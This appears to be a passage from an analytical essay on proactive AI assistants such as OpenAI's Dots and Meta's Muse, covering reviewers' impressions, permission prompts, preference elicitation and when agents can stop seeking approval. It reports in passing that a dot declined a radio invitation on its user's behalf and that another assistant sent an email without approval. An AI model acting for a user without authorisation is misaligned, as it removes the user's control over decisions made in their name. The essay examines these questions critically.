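Ortiz, a technology reporter, had been very sceptical of proactive agents and had rarely found one truly helpful. After opening the Dots tab on a whim and setting up a dot, Ortiz began to receive notifications about things it had spotted, "without having to input anything else". Some were impressive enough to change Ortiz's mind. The article is evidence that unprompted help can win over a sceptic, but it doesn't show which kinds of help did so, because it doesn't describe the notifications.

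Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, gave more detail after limited testing. Newton's dot, a blue cloud called Kicker, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents in the comparison.

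Most of these tasks needed little information about what Newton wanted. The insurance form required facts, which were in documents. The email was a draft, so Newton could decide on the wording before it went to the lawyer.

The dot also declined an invitation to appear on a radio show because it conflicted with Newton's schedule. His preferences could matter more here, since a calendar shows that two appointments clash but not which one he would rather keep. Newton may have been happy to miss the show, or may already have told the dot how to handle invitations. Without that information, an assistant could draft a refusal and wait, or ask whether the other appointment could move. Refusing would usually be right for a minor local programme, but an invitation from a national broadcaster might be worth a question.

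*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that a new dot has its own virtual computer and no access to anything else. When a task needs another tool, the dot asks the user for access to it. Voorhees thought the pacing was "really well done" and found the requests natural rather than annoying. A user who connects a calendar to move a meeting can see why the dot needs it, which is harder to see in a long list of permissions on the first day.

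Other permission steps did get in the way. Voorhees's dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and each Mac had to grant access itself. To have the dot update a script on a second machine while working in a coffee shop, Voorhees had to connect to that machine remotely, authorise the dot there and then return to the laptop. That wasn't always possible on a bad connection. Meta's Muse avoids this because it can join a private network of the user's devices. Repeating the authorisation gave the dot no information about what Voorhees wanted from the script, so removing the extra steps would save effort without leaving the dot less informed. However, the security of each machine would then depend on the network's controls.

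A single dot also means a single conversation that keeps growing and mixes work with personal matters. Voorhees had to scroll back to find things from earlier in the day because search didn't cover the dot's thread. That could make it harder for users to check what they have told the dot or find an old instruction they want to withdraw.

All three are technology writers describing their first impressions, and Voorhees had used the dot for only a few days. Their experience is good evidence that Dots can be useful without being irritating, at least at first, but requests that feel natural in the first week could become tiresome by the tenth week.

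### The case for letting the assistant begin

In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) argues that taking the initiative will make this generation of assistants succeed where earlier ones failed. Siegler writes that some people don't know what to request, while others try one idea they got from a friend and are "left with little more than a demo". Instinct avoided this by messaging its users from the start to tell them what it could do.

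Siegler quotes Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder, telling The Economist that the assistant "just works in the way I believe we all want AI to act". Shinn has a product to sell, and Stanton's reaction to the unapproved email shows that not everyone wants this. Yet the problem Siegler describes is real, and even the makers of these products have had to find out what the products are for. Altman told Ortiz that launching Dots to a limited group would help both OpenAI and its users learn how people use it.

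Siegler also gives examples of how a proactive assistant can help. An assistant reminded Siegler to reply to a message by the deadline it mentioned. Another time, an assistant found related emails that answered a question in a thread, which would have taken many minutes by hand, if it was possible at all. People can do these jobs themselves but find them tedious and put them off, sometimes until it's too late. An assistant that waits for requests can't help someone who has forgotten a deadline, because that person won't know to ask.

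The time saved can outweigh many unwanted messages. Siegler puts it at perhaps five minutes per task. If each useless message takes 30 seconds to read and dismiss, nine of them take four and a half minutes, so the user still comes out slightly ahead when only one message in ten is useful. The trade-off is worse for someone who loses concentration with every notification. Siegler accepts that assistants can annoy people by being too proactive, or put them off with creepy suggestions that reveal how much the assistant knows. In early testing, both Muse and Dots seemed to Siegler to get the balance right.

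Proactive suggestions can also reveal what users want. When a dot offers to look for a cheaper internet provider, the user learns that it can do this, and their reply shows whether they want it done. This helps with Fin's problem of not knowing which chores a customer would like to hand over.

If the user replies "No, my neighbour works for this company", the assistant learns not to suggest changing providers for as long as the neighbour works there. Silence is much harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that a user wants help with the bill. A user who doesn't want help ignores the message 95% of the time, and one who does want it ignores the message 60% of the time because they are busy. If the user doesn't reply, the chance that they want help only falls from 50% to about 39%. In this example, an assistant that treats silence as refusal will be wrong about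 39% of the time, and one that treats it as consent will be wrong about 61% of the time.

Suggestions also can't reveal preferences about things the assistant never thought to suggest. Assistants find chores by looking at emails, calendars and to-do lists, so they are likely to notice a bill or a deadline but not a friend the user keeps meaning to phone. And a user who accepts a suggestion has only agreed to start the task. Someone who wants a cheaper provider still has to choose between a low price and a contract they can leave.

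Siegler is closer to the critics on that point than the slogan suggests. Siegler writes that "permission is key", but expects people to eventually trust assistants completely with certain tasks, as many early adopters already do. The argument supports letting the assistant start a task unprompted much more than it supports letting the assistant finish every task without asking.

### Getting to know a new user

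An assistant has the least information about a user who has just signed up, which designers call the *cold start* problem. Microsoft's guidance for AI products recommends asking users about their preferences only after other solutions have failed. The software might then ask them to select their favourite films or cuisines, or to rate some examples. Microsoft warns that eliciting preferences "is cumbersome and distracts from the user's goals".

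When designers do ask, Microsoft advises them to keep the session short and fun, and to collect only the minimum needed for a meaningful experience. If possible, the session should be optional, and people should be able to continue without finishing it. Designers can also let people say more if they want to. One pitfall Microsoft mentions is that users can't see what they get in return for their personal information.

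This advice is sensible for a questionnaire on the first day, because most of the answers may never matter and the user hasn't yet seen the product do anything useful. Dots takes a similar approach. A dot starts with information from ChatGPT's memory and requests access to more tools as tasks require them. Ortiz could set one up without answering questions about hobbies or favourite airlines.

The guidance is less helpful for a question in the middle of an errand, because its examples concern films and food, where a poor recommendation does little harm. The rule for asking derived from Horvitz's work can justify a question about a two-year contract but not one about a film recommendation, even if both are equally annoying. Applying "use sparingly" to every question would save the user ten seconds but might leave them paying for a connection in an empty flat. Designers would do better to apply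 it only to questions whose answers wouldn't change what the assistant does.

Microsoft also lists self-knowledge as a benefit of asking. People who choose between cuisines or rate examples may learn about their own tastes, which they wouldn't if the software inferred those tastes silently.

Meta's Muse uses a Feed to address the cold start. Siegler considers this a clever way to help people who don't know how to begin or what to try next, but thinks direct nudges about particular things are far more powerful. A bad suggestion is less disruptive in a feed, where the user can scroll past it, than in a notification, which may interrupt a meeting. An assistant could therefore put less certain suggestions in a feed and save notifications for matters such as a deadline tonight.

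The two companies also earn money in different ways. Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI charges subscribers for Dots. A company that earns a share of each purchase has a reason to avoid questions that might end in the user buying nothing, such as "Would you rather repair the old one?" A company that charges a fixed subscription gains nothing directly from the sale but still pays for the computing. Altman described Dots as compute-intensive, so OpenAI has some reason to have the agent ask a question before it spends an hour on the wrong task. Neither company has to act on these incentives, but users still can't tell from a smooth purchase alone whether an assistant asked enough.

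### When a dot can stop asking for approval

OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time, according to Steele. A dot can handle those purchases safely only if it uses what it has learned from earlier tasks.

Some of that learning takes hardly any extra effort from the user. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a dot turns an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts, then carries the user's edits across the drafts. The user would have edited the first draft anyway, and each change shows the dot something about the style they want without it having to ask. This works because the user sees the draft before anyone else does. With a broadband contract, the user might not find a problem until they try to leave, too late for their feedback to help the dot choose a better one.

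Custom Rules let users state preferences in advance. Someone who was happy with the television refund might want a rule telling the dot to claim price matches by itself and report the result. Someone like Stanton might want one that requires approval for every email. These are interaction preferences, and users have to know them before writing the rules, so they may write the most useful ones only after something has gone well or badly. A rule about approving emails also doesn't cover what the emails should contain.

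Even 50 approvals without a change are weaker evidence than they seem that a user can stop checking a dot's purchases. A dot that chose badly 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making 50 good choices in a row. The user may also have approved bad choices without noticing, since people in experiments often accepted plans that only looked reasonable. A 6% error rate may be acceptable for cat litter, since the user can return the wrong brand, but for flights it would mean about one bad booking in every 17.

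The 50 purchases also have to resemble the next one. If they were all groceries, they are good evidence that the dot knows which coffee the user drinks, but almost no evidence that it knows whether the user would pay $80 more for a flight that leaves at ten. A dot could reasonably stop asking about coffee after a few months while still asking about flights. Some shops will slow this down because they have banned AI agents from their platforms.
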